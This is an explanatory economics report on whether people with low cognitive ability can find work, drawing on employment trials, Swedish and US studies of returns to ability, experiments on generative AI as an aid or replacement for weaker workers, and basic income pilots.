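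Thornton and Decker (1990) report the results in *The Transitional Employment Training Demonstration*. The researchers randomly chose 375 of these people to be offered services by eight organisations in 13 communities. The other 370 could use any other help they found. The organisations' staff looked for an ordinary job that suited each person in the first group. A coach then taught them the work at the workplace, along with practical matters such as how to travel there and get on with colleagues. The coach gradually withdrew, and the programme paid for at most a year of help.

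The organisations placed two thirds of the group in jobs, and half of those people settled into a job that could be permanent. In the third year, 45 per cent of the group had a job outside a sheltered workshop, compared with 30 per cent of people who had not been offered the programme. Over the three years, the programme raised average earnings by 85 per cent. People with lower IQ scores were about as likely as the others to get a job.

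Decker and Thornton followed both groups for six years in *The Long-Term Effects of Transitional Employment Services* and found that the increase in earnings had hardly declined.

The dollar gains were small, though. Average earnings in the third year, counting people who earned nothing, rose by $742 to roughly $1,900, when a full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid about $7,000. Hardly anyone became self-supporting, and disability payments fell by only 2 per cent. Most of those with ordinary jobs could still get help from a coach or a training programme.

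The services cost about $5,600 per person. At the third year's rate, the extra earnings alone would take more than seven years to match that. Decker and Thornton still conclude that society as a whole gained, because people also used sheltered workshops and other services less. In terms of the hiring condition, the public paid for support that no employer would have paid for, and that support made the work worthwhile.

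The participants were far from typical. Only around 5 per cent of the roughly 13,000 people invited took part, and they were younger and had better work histories than those who did not. Staff had also judged that they could help each participant. The trial therefore shows that some people with an IQ of 57 can hold an ordinary job with help, but it does not show how many.

The quality of the help made a great difference. The best of the eight projects raised earnings by about $2,000 a year. According to *Effective Employment Services for Persons with Mental Retardation*, the successful projects adapted their help to each person, found jobs in many different occupations and continued their support for a relatively long time. This kind of help is hard to provide on a large scale, because somebody has to find each job individually and a country with millions of people to place would need a very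 large number of good coaches.

### A slope or a cliff

Much of the alarm about low IQ scores comes from assuming that a single cut-off score separates people who can work from people who can't. If that cut-off rose from 80 to 90, the unemployable share of adults would rise from about 9 to 25 per cent. In the United States, each point would add more than 3 million people.

The evidence looks much more like a gradual decline in employment as ability falls than a minimum below which people cannot work. Low-scoring Norwegian conscripts could expect only 11 per cent fewer years in employment than other men, and in the OECD's survey about 65 per cent of the least numerate adults had jobs. In Project 100,000, most men who scored just above the military minimum passed the same training as everyone else, although they failed it about twice as often.

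Forecasts depend heavily on whether employment declines gradually with IQ or drops sharply below some minimum. In the British survey, employment at age 42 was 13 percentage points lower among people with borderline scores than among those with higher ones. The average IQs of two such groups are about 25 points apart, so employment fell by roughly half a percentage point for each IQ point. If work became harder, so that everyone's chance of having a job fell to that of someone who now scores 10 points lower, employment would fall by about 5 percentage points, or 10 million people in the United States. If there were instead a minimum IQ for having a job, raising it by 10 points would exclude an additional 32 million people.

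Ten million people is still a very large number, and the calculation assumes that the slope stays the same. The slope would become steeper if employers had many more applicants to choose from. However, half a point probably overstates the effect of reasoning alone, since people with low scores also tend to have worse health and fewer qualifications.

Individual jobs can have something close to a minimum level of ability. Few people who cannot follow a wiring diagram are worth employing as electricians, and the Navy came close to such a limit with its airframe repairers. But the minimum differs between jobs, and many people who fall short in one can do another. Employers also differ in how much help they can give, and workers in how hard they try. Across a whole economy, therefore, people's chances of being employable decline gradually as ability falls. There would be a single minimum for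 all work only if the undemanding jobs disappeared or all became harder together.

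## Is work demanding more cognitive ability, and does AI raise or lower the bar?

Findings on whether jobs have come to demand more cognitive ability seem to conflict. In Sweden, employment has shifted towards occupations whose workers score higher on ability tests. But in Sweden, Norway and possibly the United States, cognitive ability came to add less to pay, which is odd if employers increasingly needed it.

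### Where jobs have grown

Hensvik and Skans (2020), in *The Skill-Specific Impact of Past and Projected Occupational Decline*, used the draft-board results of about 90 per cent of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1976. Each man had four scores from written tests of vocabulary, technical knowledge, spatial ability and reasoning, and four from an interview with a psychologist. They calculated the average total score in each of about 110 occupations, counting only men who had been at their workplace for at least three years, because short-term workers, such as students waiting tables for a summer, are a poor guide to what a job requires. They then ranked the occupations by their workers' scores in 2001 and looked at how much each had grown by 2013.

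When economists rank occupations by pay, as they usually do, the best-paid and worst-paid occupations grow while those in the middle shrink. Many have read this as growth in both high-skilled and low-skilled work. Hensvik and Skans ranked occupations by ability instead and found that those with higher scores grew faster, all the way up the ranking. An occupation ten places higher grew by about 2.6 percentage points more.

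The two patterns are compatible because the shrinking middle-paid occupations, such as metalworking and office clerical work, paid well relative to their workers' ability scores, while the growing low-paid occupations, such as customer service, employed people with relatively high scores for the pay. Among the lower-paid half of occupations, those that ranked higher for ability than for pay grew by about 19 percentage points more than the rest. A machinist who lost his job might therefore find that the nearest growing occupation paid less but employed people who scored higher than he did.

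But these scores are averages for each occupation, and many workers score well below them. The ranking also accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences in growth between occupations, and half of the total score measures personality. When Hensvik and Skans separated the eight scores, they found that occupations grew faster when their workers scored higher on vocabulary, technical knowledge and social maturity (responsibility, independence and being outgoing). Among otherwise similar occupations, those whose workers did better on the reasoning test grew more slowly. These separate results are less certain than the overall one, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but they give little support to the idea that jobs have shifted towards pure reasoning.

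Hensvik and Skans found the same overall pattern when they replaced actual growth with two forecasts, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections and Frey and Osborne's list of jobs at risk from computers. The shift towards higher scorers was even stronger in the forecasts, but both were made before language models could write a letter or a program.

### What employers pay for

Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, compared Swedish men's draft-board scores for cognitive and non-cognitive ability with their pay at ages 38 to 42, for each year from 1992 to 2013. The return to an ability is how much more, in per cent, a man earned if he scored one standard deviation higher on that ability and the same on the other. In private firms, the return to non-cognitive ability doubled, from about 7 to 14 per cent. The return to cognitive ability rose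 in the late 1990s and fell after 2000.

The economist David Deming offers one explanation for the growing value of social skills. If one colleague is better at analysis and another at writing, they produce more by swapping tasks, but only if they can agree on who does what and trust each other to do it. People with good social skills lose less time on this coordination, which a machine cannot easily do for them. Deming found that American employment and pay both grew faster in occupations that rely on social skills. In Sweden, the relative return to non-cognitive ability rose more where firms invested heavily in computers or moved work abroad. However, most of the increase went to the best-paid tenth of workers, so it did little for people near the wage floor.

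For unemployability, it matters more whether low scorers became less likely to have a job. Edin and colleagues found that both kinds of ability became better predictors of having a job in the early 1990s, when a severe slump cut the employment rate of people in their late thirties and early forties from 91 to 85 per cent. The link weakened again as jobs returned over the next two decades. So low scorers of this age did not fall further behind in finding work over the years when Swedish employment was shifting towards occupations with higher scorers.

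### How both findings can hold

Suppose an economy has 100 jobs that need good reasoning and 100 people who reason well enough to do them. Twenty years later it has 120 such jobs and 130 such people. Employment has shifted towards jobs that need good reasoning, yet employers can fill them more easily than before and have less reason to pay extra for that ability.

Something like this seems to have happened in Sweden. *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills* (Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues, 2021) compared men born between 1962 and 1975, who all took the same tests at about 18. The average reasoning score rose by 4.5 percentile points, or roughly 2 IQ points, while the extra earnings associated with scoring 10 percentile points higher in reasoning fell from about 4.8 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

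Hermo and colleagues think that people also adjusted to what employers wanted. Vocabulary scores fell by 2.8 percentile points over the same period. The return to vocabulary fell from about 1.6 to 0.9 per cent for every 10 percentile points, a much larger proportional drop than for reasoning. If better health or nutrition had been the only cause, both scores should have risen. In their model, parents and schools put more effort into whichever skill pays relatively better, which accounts for 36 per cent of the rise in reasoning, and other causes such as health and teaching account for the rest. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but Swedish school curricula did shift their emphasis from knowledge to reasoning during these years.

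The two Swedish studies are in some tension, because one found that workers in growing occupations had good vocabularies and the other found that the reward for vocabulary fell. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Hermo and colleagues suggest that computing jobs grew at the expense of jobs such as sales, which need more knowledge of a particular field. They judged occupations by what the work involves, whereas Hensvik and Skans looked at the people who do it. It is therefore safer to conclude that ability in general became more common in growing occupations than to say which kind of ability did.

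The American evidence for a falling return to cognitive skill is weaker. Castex and Dechter compared people who were teenagers or young adults in 1979 with teenagers in 1997, and concluded that AFQT scores mattered less for pay in the later group. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* (Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa, 2024) repeated the comparison. The extra pay for each additional point on an adjusted AFQT scale fell from 0.68 to 0.46 per cent among white men but hardly changed among white women.

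The younger group, however, contained more people with very low scores. This can lower the overall return even if employers pay the same as before at every score. For example, an extra point might add 0.2 per cent to pay at the bottom of the scale and 0.8 per cent everywhere else, in both generations. The overall return is then 0.68 per cent if the bottom counts for 20 per cent of the average, but 0.47 per cent if it counts for 55 per cent. When Hellerstein and colleagues gave both generations the same spread of scores, the fall among white men disappeared. This problem is less likely to explain the Swedish results, because Edin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each birth year.

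A falling return to cognitive ability may mean that employers care less about ability, which would help people with low scores. Or it may mean that employers have more high-scoring applicants to choose from, which would make it harder for people with low scores to find work. The Swedish employment figures suggest that it had not become much harder by 2013.

### One adult in three

Nearly one in three adults in rich countries has weak literacy, weak numeracy or both, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), which draws on the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. These adults typically struggle to find a single fact in a short text, fill in a basic form or do everyday calculations with whole numbers. The share is 13 per cent in Japan, 37 per cent in the United States and 61 per cent in Chile.

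It has risen in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both this survey and the previous one, and fallen only in Denmark and Finland. Part of the reason is that populations now include more old people and more immigrants, who often take the test in a second language. With the same mix of ages and origins as in the earlier survey, seven countries would have seen their share fall, including Sweden, Canada and England. In Austria, this adjustment reduces a rise of about 10 percentage points to about 6. But it makes almost no difference in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, where people of the same age and background seem to have weaker skills than a decade ago. (The OECD also changed how it tests the weakest readers, so small differences between the surveys mean little.)

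Most of these people have jobs despite their weak skills. The OECD's figures imply that about 64 per cent are employed, compared with 77 per cent of adults with medium skills. Workers with weak skills earn $20.50 an hour on average, $5 less than those with medium skills.

If jobs do become more demanding, these adults are badly placed to keep up, because they are about half as likely as other adults to take part in training. The OECD attributes this to bad memories of school, a lack of money, and jobs that offer neither time nor encouragement to learn. Many also do not realise that their skills are weak. Training can work for them, but it has to be long and closely tied to their job, and someone usually has to seek them out.

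### AI as an aid to weaker workers

Early experiments with generative AI mostly suggested that it lowers the cognitive ability that work requires. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, review the main experiments and add their own.

| Who took part | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved an hour | Novices and weaker agents gained 30–34%, the most experienced very little |
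| 444 graduate professionals, writing tasks | Quality up by 0.45 standard deviations, and faster work | People who wrote worse without AI |
| 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | The weaker half improved by 43%, the stronger half by 17% |
| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |
| Entrepreneurs in Kenya | No clear effect on revenue or profit | Strong performers gained, weak ones lost |

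Most of these studies covered people in a single occupation or firm, using tools that are now several generations old. The support agents seem to have learned something from their assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that when the assistant broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it.

A larger experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that the gap between workers can also narrow because the best ones do worse. In early 2024, the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired support agents an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with the assistant identified problems about 8 per cent faster and received slightly better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within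 three days. The weakest agents improved most. Among the best fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. Agents usually handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

Even weak support agents have already been hired, so these studies provide little evidence about people who struggle to get hired. Cruces and colleagues came closer to studying such people by recruiting 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 from the general public in late 2025. About half had either never started a degree or completed less than half of one. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and had to study several documents and write a reply explaining the cause and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

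Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14, and the less educated people who had AI did much better than the more educated people who did not. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without help. The less educated people who had used AI did a little better than those who had not, but the gap between them and the more educated AI users widened again, to 0.20 standard deviations.

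This is the best evidence so far that AI can help people do work that is normally beyond them. But even the less educated group had finished high school and could use a computer well enough to belong to an online survey panel. Education is also only a rough guide to cognitive ability. Nobody has tested how much an assistant would help someone with an IQ of 80.

### AI as a replacement

In the same experiment, almost two thirds of those who used the assistant pasted its text into their reply in full. Among those who relied heavily on it, people who spent little time on the task scored as well as those who spent longer. This could put the jobs of the people the assistant helped at risk, because an employer might question whether it needs a person for the task.

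Whether a firm hires someone depends on what that person adds to what the machine could do alone. Suppose two agents answer customers' questions and the wage floor is $12 an hour.

| Value of an hour's work | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without AI | $14 | $24 |
| Agent with an AI assistant | $26 | $30 |
| AI without an agent | $16 | $16 |
| What the agent adds to the AI | $10 | $14 |

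The AI assistant cuts the gap between the agents from $10 to $4, and both are easily worth hiring as long as it needs a person to send its messages. Once it can answer customers by itself, each agent is worth only what they add to its work. The stronger agent is still worth at least the wage floor, but the weaker one no longer is, even though the assistant helped the weaker one more. An experiment that compares people with and without AI cannot detect this because it does not include the AI working alone.

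At Alibaba, customers first talk to a chatbot and reach a human agent only if it fails to solve their problem. As chatbots improve, the cases left for human agents will probably be the harder ones. That would raise the ability needed for the remaining jobs, even if each agent had a better AI assistant.

This applies less to the many people with low scores who clean, pack, cook or care for others, because a chatbot neither helps them much nor replaces them. For now, the risk of replacement is greatest in work such as customer service, one of the low-paid occupations that grew in Sweden while others shrank.

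### AI as a tool that takes ability to use

AI widened the gap in Kenya, perhaps because entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask, whether the advice suited their business, and whether to follow it, while support agents receive suggestions about the customer they are serving. The more able participants again gained more in a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues also describe.

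Even people with good judgement can miss an AI's mistakes. When the consultants in the table worked on a problem that was beyond the AI of the time, those who used it were 19 per cent less likely to find the right answer. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

The ability to use AI well may not be the same as cognitive ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject either with AI or with ordinary materials. AI helped on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited. The benefit depended on how well people could get useful answers out of the AI, discard the bad ones and check the rest. People who were poor at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. This is mildly encouraging, because people may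 be able to learn these habits more easily than they can raise their IQ. However, the participants resembled people starting office careers. Among the general public, skill at checking answers could depend much more on reasoning and reading.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI programming assistants help beginners or experienced developers more. In the earlier experiments, less experienced developers gained most. In a trial described in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), 16 experienced developers working on their own familiar projects took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. But a study of more than 160,000 developers, also in Cruces and colleagues' review, found that experienced developers gained and beginners hardly did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which access to AI widened the gap in people's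 ability to evaluate and correct code.

Agents that complete whole tasks may explain some of this disagreement, because they greatly widen the gap between doing work and understanding it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used a coding agent with people who used a chatbot. Among chatbot users, stronger programmers did the first task more accurately. Among agent users, skill made no difference to accuracy, so by that measure the agent removed the bar. But stronger programmers still understood the code much better, whichever tool they had used. When the agent users had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared, and skilled and unskilled people struggled about equally.

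An employer who needs only the finished program may therefore have no preference between skilled and unskilled users, and may soon need neither, but one who needs somebody to notice when the program is wrong will prefer the skilled user. Today's differences may not be permanent. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that professional developers at a robotics company who had an agent finished no more tasks than those without, and were no faster, partly because they had little experience of working with one. The quality of their code had begun to catch up with the other group's by the second day of the trial.

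Firms can also change the tool instead of the worker. In Anand and Idan's experiment, giving people a map of the subject's main concepts reduced the differences in how well they did. A warehouse or care home could do something similar with an AI assistant that reads instructions aloud, gives one step at a time and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong. This would reduce the cost of supporting a slow learner, and might let a firm profitably employ them at the wage floor. In office work, though, if a procedure is simple enough for anybody to follow with an AI's help, the AI can often do it alone.

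## Do people work less when they are given a guaranteed income?

If AI leaves many people without work, governments could pay everyone a basic income. In most trials in rich countries, people who received unconditional cash worked about as much as before or slightly less, but no rich country has tried permanently paying everyone enough to live on. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a basic income in 2016 and wanted smaller trials first. He and OpenAI have since given more than $24 million to one of the largest American trials, in Texas and Illinois, according to The 19th (2024). The research lab that ran the trial works independently of them.

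### Extra money and the penalty on working

People who receive money whether or not they work may work less because they can afford more free time. Economists call this the income effect. A basic income can also encourage work if it replaces a benefit that shrinks as people earn more, because people keep the full payment when they take a job. This is the substitution effect, the response to a change in how much people gain by working.

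In Finland in 2017, for example, an unemployed person's benefit fell by 50 cents for every euro they earned above €300 a month. The basic income that Finland tested stayed at €560 a month however much the person earned. The table leaves out income tax and housing benefit, and assumes that somebody with no earnings would get €560 under either system.

| Monthly earnings | Total income with the benefit | Total income with the basic income |
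|---|---|---|
| €0 | €560 | €560 |
| €300 | €860 | €860 |
| €1,000 | €1,210 | €1,560 |
| €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,560 |

An unemployed woman who takes a job at €2,000 a month gains €1,440 under the benefit rules and €2,000 with the basic income, so the basic income gives her more reason to take the job. Her neighbour already earns €2,000 and receives no benefit. The basic income gives him an extra €560, so he could cut his earnings to €1,440 and still have as much as he does now.

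The scheme also has to be funded. If a 25 per cent tax on all earnings paid for it, the woman's new job would make her only €1,500 better off, hardly more than under the old benefit. Anyone earning over €2,240 would pay more in tax than they received from the scheme. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) notes that a basic income funded by progressive taxes leaves only people with low earnings better off overall. A trial that hands out money without raising taxes therefore makes work more attractive than a national scheme would.

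Supporters add that cash can help people work by paying for childcare or a car repair. Theory alone cannot settle which of these effects is largest.

There is good evidence that people work more when work pays better, at least if they can choose their hours. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) gave randomly chosen sellers of a Swedish street paper a 25 per cent bonus on each copy they sold by mobile payment. These sellers sold more papers, worked longer hours and took fewer days off, whereas some economists think that people in such work aim for a fixed income and go home once they reach it. Unemployed people would have to find an employer before they could respond in the same way.

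American experiments in the 1970s paid a guaranteed income but reduced it as people earned more. This discouraged work in two ways, because people had less need for wages and gained less from each extra dollar they earned. People worked less, and women cut back more than men. Recent trials have mostly tested one of these effects at a time.

| Place | Who received the money | Comparison group | Payment |
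|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 people on the minimum unemployment benefit | Others on the same benefit | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing the benefit |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 with low incomes | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month for 3 years |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | 1,580 people | €1,200 a month for 3 years |
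| Anderson, South Carolina, 2023–25 | 40 people with low incomes | 53 people who got $10 a month | $200 a month for 2 years |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in some villages | Similar villages | $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or $500 at once |
| Alaska, permanent | Every resident | None chosen at random | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 |

### Finland: a larger reward for finding work

The 2,000 people in the Finnish trial were chosen at random from the benefit rolls and could not refuse, so the results are not limited to volunteers. Recipients without a job had about as much money as before, so the trial mainly tested how people respond when they keep more of their pay. An average unemployed person who took a job at €2,000 a month lost 65.5 per cent of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits, including housing benefit. The basic income cut that loss to 42.5 per cent.

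*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that basic income recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. The true effect could be anything from about 2 days fewer to 5 days more. In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group. But by then the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefit, which affected the two groups differently, so it is unclear how much of this difference was due to the basic income.

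This is a small response to a large incentive. VATT, the research institute where two of the three economists worked, says the trial improved incentives more than any realistic national policy could. Verho and colleagues suggest that many recipients lacked skills that employers wanted. A third had only a basic education, and long-term unemployment was common. The basic income increased the gain from working most for jobs paying around €2,000 a month, such as full-time cleaning, but many recipients may have been unable to get such a job at the going wage, however much of it they could keep.

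Recipients no longer had to look for work or attend employment programmes to get their money. Attendance at the programmes stayed high, partly because people who attended received extra payments totalling up to almost €14 a day.

### Texas and Illinois: $1,000 a month for three years

The trial in Texas and Illinois is the best test so far of what extra income does. Recipients' household incomes had averaged about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised them by 40 per cent. Most kept any public benefits they already had. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government database that grades research, rates the study's design "High". People in the comparison group also received a monthly payment, so they did not know they were in a comparison group (Inclusive Economy Lab, 2025). After two and a half years, 96 per cent of participants still answered the main survey.

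*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) estimates that the payments lowered the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points. The surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, and employers' wage reports alone show a fall of 6.6 points. Wage reports leave out some contract, temporary and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into such work.

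Recipients worked one to two hours a week less on average and earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every $100 a recipient got, the household earned about $28 less, so it was still about $72 better off.

Most of the change came from people who left their main job rather than a second one, and they spent most of the freed time on leisure. Recipients' jobs were no better paid or more pleasant than those in the comparison group, although supporters of guaranteed income often hope that people will use the security to hold out for a better job. Recipients' periods without work became 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months. They were more likely to look for work but applied for fewer jobs.

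The effect grew during the trial. Towards the end, recipients did more to find work and began to catch up. After the payments stopped, the gap in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This suggests that many who had stopped working could find jobs again, but the figures are too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss for some.

People without a bachelor's degree seem to have cut back on work more than graduates, who may not have cut back at all. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because they compared many groups, and some differences will arise by chance. If the difference is real, people with fewer qualifications would be the most likely to leave work when they received a basic income. The trial provides little evidence about people who already struggle to hold any job, since it excluded anyone on federal disability benefits.

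### South Carolina and Germany

García, Warren and Watson (2025), in *Basic Income and the Dynamics of Employment and Human Capital*, report a much larger fall in employment in Anderson, South Carolina. Six months after payments of $200 a month began, employment among recipients was 58 per cent lower than in the comparison group. After 15 months, with nine months of payments left, employment in the two groups was level again. Recipients had also done more to look after their health. García and colleagues conclude that people took time off, dealt with health problems and went back to work.

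That is plausible, but the trial was tiny. The researchers recruited people through a local charity, and only 40 received the $200, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Targeting Rural Poverty* (2024). If 20 of the 40 would otherwise have had jobs, a 58 per cent fall means about 12 fewer people were working. A few unrelated illnesses or layoffs could change the result a great deal. In the much larger trial in Texas and Illinois, the effect was still growing after 15 months.

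*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients in Germany were 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. But the trial had only 107 recipients, so the true effect could be a fall or a rise of up to about 5 points. The American estimate of 4.1 points lies within that range, so the two trials do not contradict each other. German recipients also worked 1.3 hours a week less, much like the Americans, though the German difference may be due to chance.

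A few recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 per cent of the €1,200 monthly payment. This estimate is uncertain too, and the true loss could be zero.

More than 2 million people applied to the German trial, but it accepted only those who had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and had not been unemployed for more than a year. Most recipients therefore had a job they could keep, whereas the Finnish recipients had to find one.

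### Kenya and Alaska

The Kenyan trial is one of the few that pay everybody in a community. A charity provides the money, and economists including Tavneet Suri and Abhijit Banerjee compare the villages that receive it with similar villages that do not. After two years, people in the villages that received money worked as many hours as people in the other villages, but they did less farm work for wages and spent more time running their own small businesses.

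Villagers who expected payments for 12 years saved and invested more than those who expected them for two, although both groups had received the same amount so far. A short trial can therefore miss how people behave when they can count on a long-term income. The effect on work is harder to apply to rich countries. Someone in extreme poverty may only need a little money to open a stall, while a customer-service agent who has lost her job to AI would need far more to create a new job for herself.

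Alaska's dividend is universal and permanent but small. Jones and Marinescu, as summarised by Bernhard and colleagues, found that it did not affect employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) also cites a less favourable study, in which a 10 per cent rise in income reduced work by up to 1.5 per cent among men and 1.8 per cent among married women.

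The two findings are closer than they look. The 2019 dividend added about 5 per cent to an income of $30,000. Even the less favourable study implies that somebody with that income would reduce their work by less than 1 per cent in response, which is hard to detect. Alaskans also spend their dividends, and the jobs this creates may hide a small fall in how much people want to work.

### Why two reviews disagree

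Cities, charities and other organisations ran at least 122 guaranteed-income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 American pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation supports guaranteed income and paid for some of the earliest pilots.

Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, reviewed the 30 pilots that assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points across all 30 pilots but fell by 3.2 points in the four largest.

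| Pilot | Recipients | Change in share with a job (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 |
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 |
| The other 26 | 185 on average | +1.4 on average |

The average of 0.8 gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as the one in Los Angeles. If every recipient counts equally, the average fall is about 0.4 points.

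Small pilots are also much less precise. Suppose that half of all participants would have a job anyway and that cash has no effect on employment. A pilot with 150 recipients and 180 people in the comparison group could easily show a difference of up to 11 percentage points in either direction by chance. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 others, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points. The most extreme results among the 30 pilots, a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, and a rise of 20 in Denver, both came from pilots with 402 recipients or fewer.

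People who drop out can also bias the results. Pilots that reported their dropout rates lost an average of 37 per cent of participants. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients and 100 other people, and 50 in each group have jobs. All the recipients answer the final survey, but 20 of the employed people in the comparison group are too busy to respond. Employment then appears to be 50 per cent among recipients and 37.5 per cent among the others, even though the money had no effect. If the busy people were recipients instead, the cash would seem to have reduced work. Larger pilots can have this problem too, and the one in Los Angeles lost 55 per cent of its participants. Texas and Illinois therefore provide a more reliable estimate than the average of the four.

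Economic Security Project also includes pilots without a comparison group. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 per cent, and in Saint Paul, Minnesota, from 49 to 63 per cent. But people often join such programmes when they are out of work, and some of them would have found jobs anyway. In Arlington, Virginia, which did have a comparison group, recipients' median earnings rose by 36 per cent, but the comparison group's also rose by 9 per cent without the cash.

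The reviews sometimes measure different things in the same pilot. Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew list the effect on employment in Ithaca as zero, because they measure recipients against the comparison group and count any paid job. Both figures are correct if, for example, some recipients moved from part-time to full-time work.

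Economic Security Project is less convincing when it says that people who cut their hours mostly gave up second jobs or overtime to look after their families. It points out that single parents in the Texas and Illinois trial were 18 per cent less likely to have two jobs. But Vivalt and colleagues found that, among all participants, those who gave up a job mostly left their main one, and time spent on childcare hardly changed.

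Giving people money can be worthwhile even if it does not raise employment. The Economic Security Project accepts in *Guaranteed Income* that employment did not change in the Fresno, California, pilot, but argues that long-run averages do not show what cash does in a crisis. When pandemic aid ended during the Oakland pilot, recipients had steadier incomes and worried less about bills than people who did not receive the payments. This is a good argument for cash support, but it does not show that cash increases work.

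### What the trials cannot show

Recipients in the American and German trials knew when their payments would stop. Someone who will need a job again in three years has good reason not to leave one now, so a permanent income might reduce work more. Or it might reduce work less in any given year, because people who expected the money for life could rest or study at any time, not just in the next three years.

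Few of the payments were enough to live on. The Texas and Illinois trial paid $1,000 a month to people whose households averaged three members, which was too little to replace most families' wages. A trial that paid new mothers in four American cities $333 a month for about six years found no effect on whether they worked, but hardly anyone could give up a job for that amount.

Lottery winners come closer than trial participants to having a large and lasting income. In research that Corinth and Mayhew cite, American winners earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income, about three times the 16-cent drop in recipients' own earnings in the Texas and Illinois trials. The lottery figure depends on how fast researchers assume winners spend the money, and winners tend to have higher incomes than people in the trials. It is still a reason to expect that a generous permanent income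 would reduce work more than the trials did.

A trial also pays too few people to change wages. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that if everyone had a basic income, workers could more easily refuse bad jobs, and employers might have to pay more or treat people better. Some employers would buy machines instead. People might also feel less pressure to work if many of their friends had stopped. Corinth and Mayhew mention such changes in social norms as one reason for caution, and they doubt that the pilots' results would apply in an economy transformed by AI.

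If that economy were short of jobs, a fall in recipients' employment would matter less. Suppose 100 people want to work but employers offer only 90 jobs. If 4 of the 90 workers receive a basic income and quit, employers can replace them with 4 of the 10 unemployed people, as long as those people can do the jobs. Ninety people still work, but a trial that followed only the 4 who quit would record a large fall in employment. Today, an employer who loses a worker may be unable to replace her, and the economy then produces less.

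## Would a guaranteed income leave people without a way back into work?

In the most reliable American trial, about 4 in 100 people who received an extra $1,000 a month stopped working, and some of them seemed to return after the payments ended. But someone whose occupation has been automated might live on a guaranteed income for decades. They could find it hard to return to work if their skills had faded or the government had stopped trying to find them a job.

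### The charge against cash

In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, accuses supporters of a basic income of accepting mass joblessness when they should be preventing it. He expects payments to everybody to use up money that could create jobs. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he writes that the basic income Andrew Yang proposed when he ran for president would cost over $3 trillion a year, and that half of that would pay for 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, in fields such as childcare, elder care and school counselling.

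The gap in cost is smaller than it looks, because most people would return some or all of a basic income through higher taxes. But for each unemployed person, a cheque usually costs less than a job. In the 1930s, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed, President Franklin Roosevelt chose public works even though aides told him that paying people could be much cheaper than housing, feeding and supervising them. Another government might choose cheques, and would then face less pressure to do more once nobody was destitute. This isn't inevitable, since Sweden and Denmark have long combined generous benefits with heavy spending on retraining, though they usually require unemployed people to take part.

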